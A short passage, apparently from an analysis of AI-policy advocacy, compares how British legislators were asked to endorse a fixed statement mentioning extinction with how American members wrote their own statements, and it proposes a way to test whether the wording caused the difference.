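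García Martínez gave British legislators a finished text of four sentences and asked for a yes or no, so anyone who wanted to support AI rules through her campaign had to accept the word "extinction". American members wrote their own statements and could leave the word out. Some of the difference between the two countries may therefore come from how legislators were asked. An American campaign could test this by offering members of Congress the same text.
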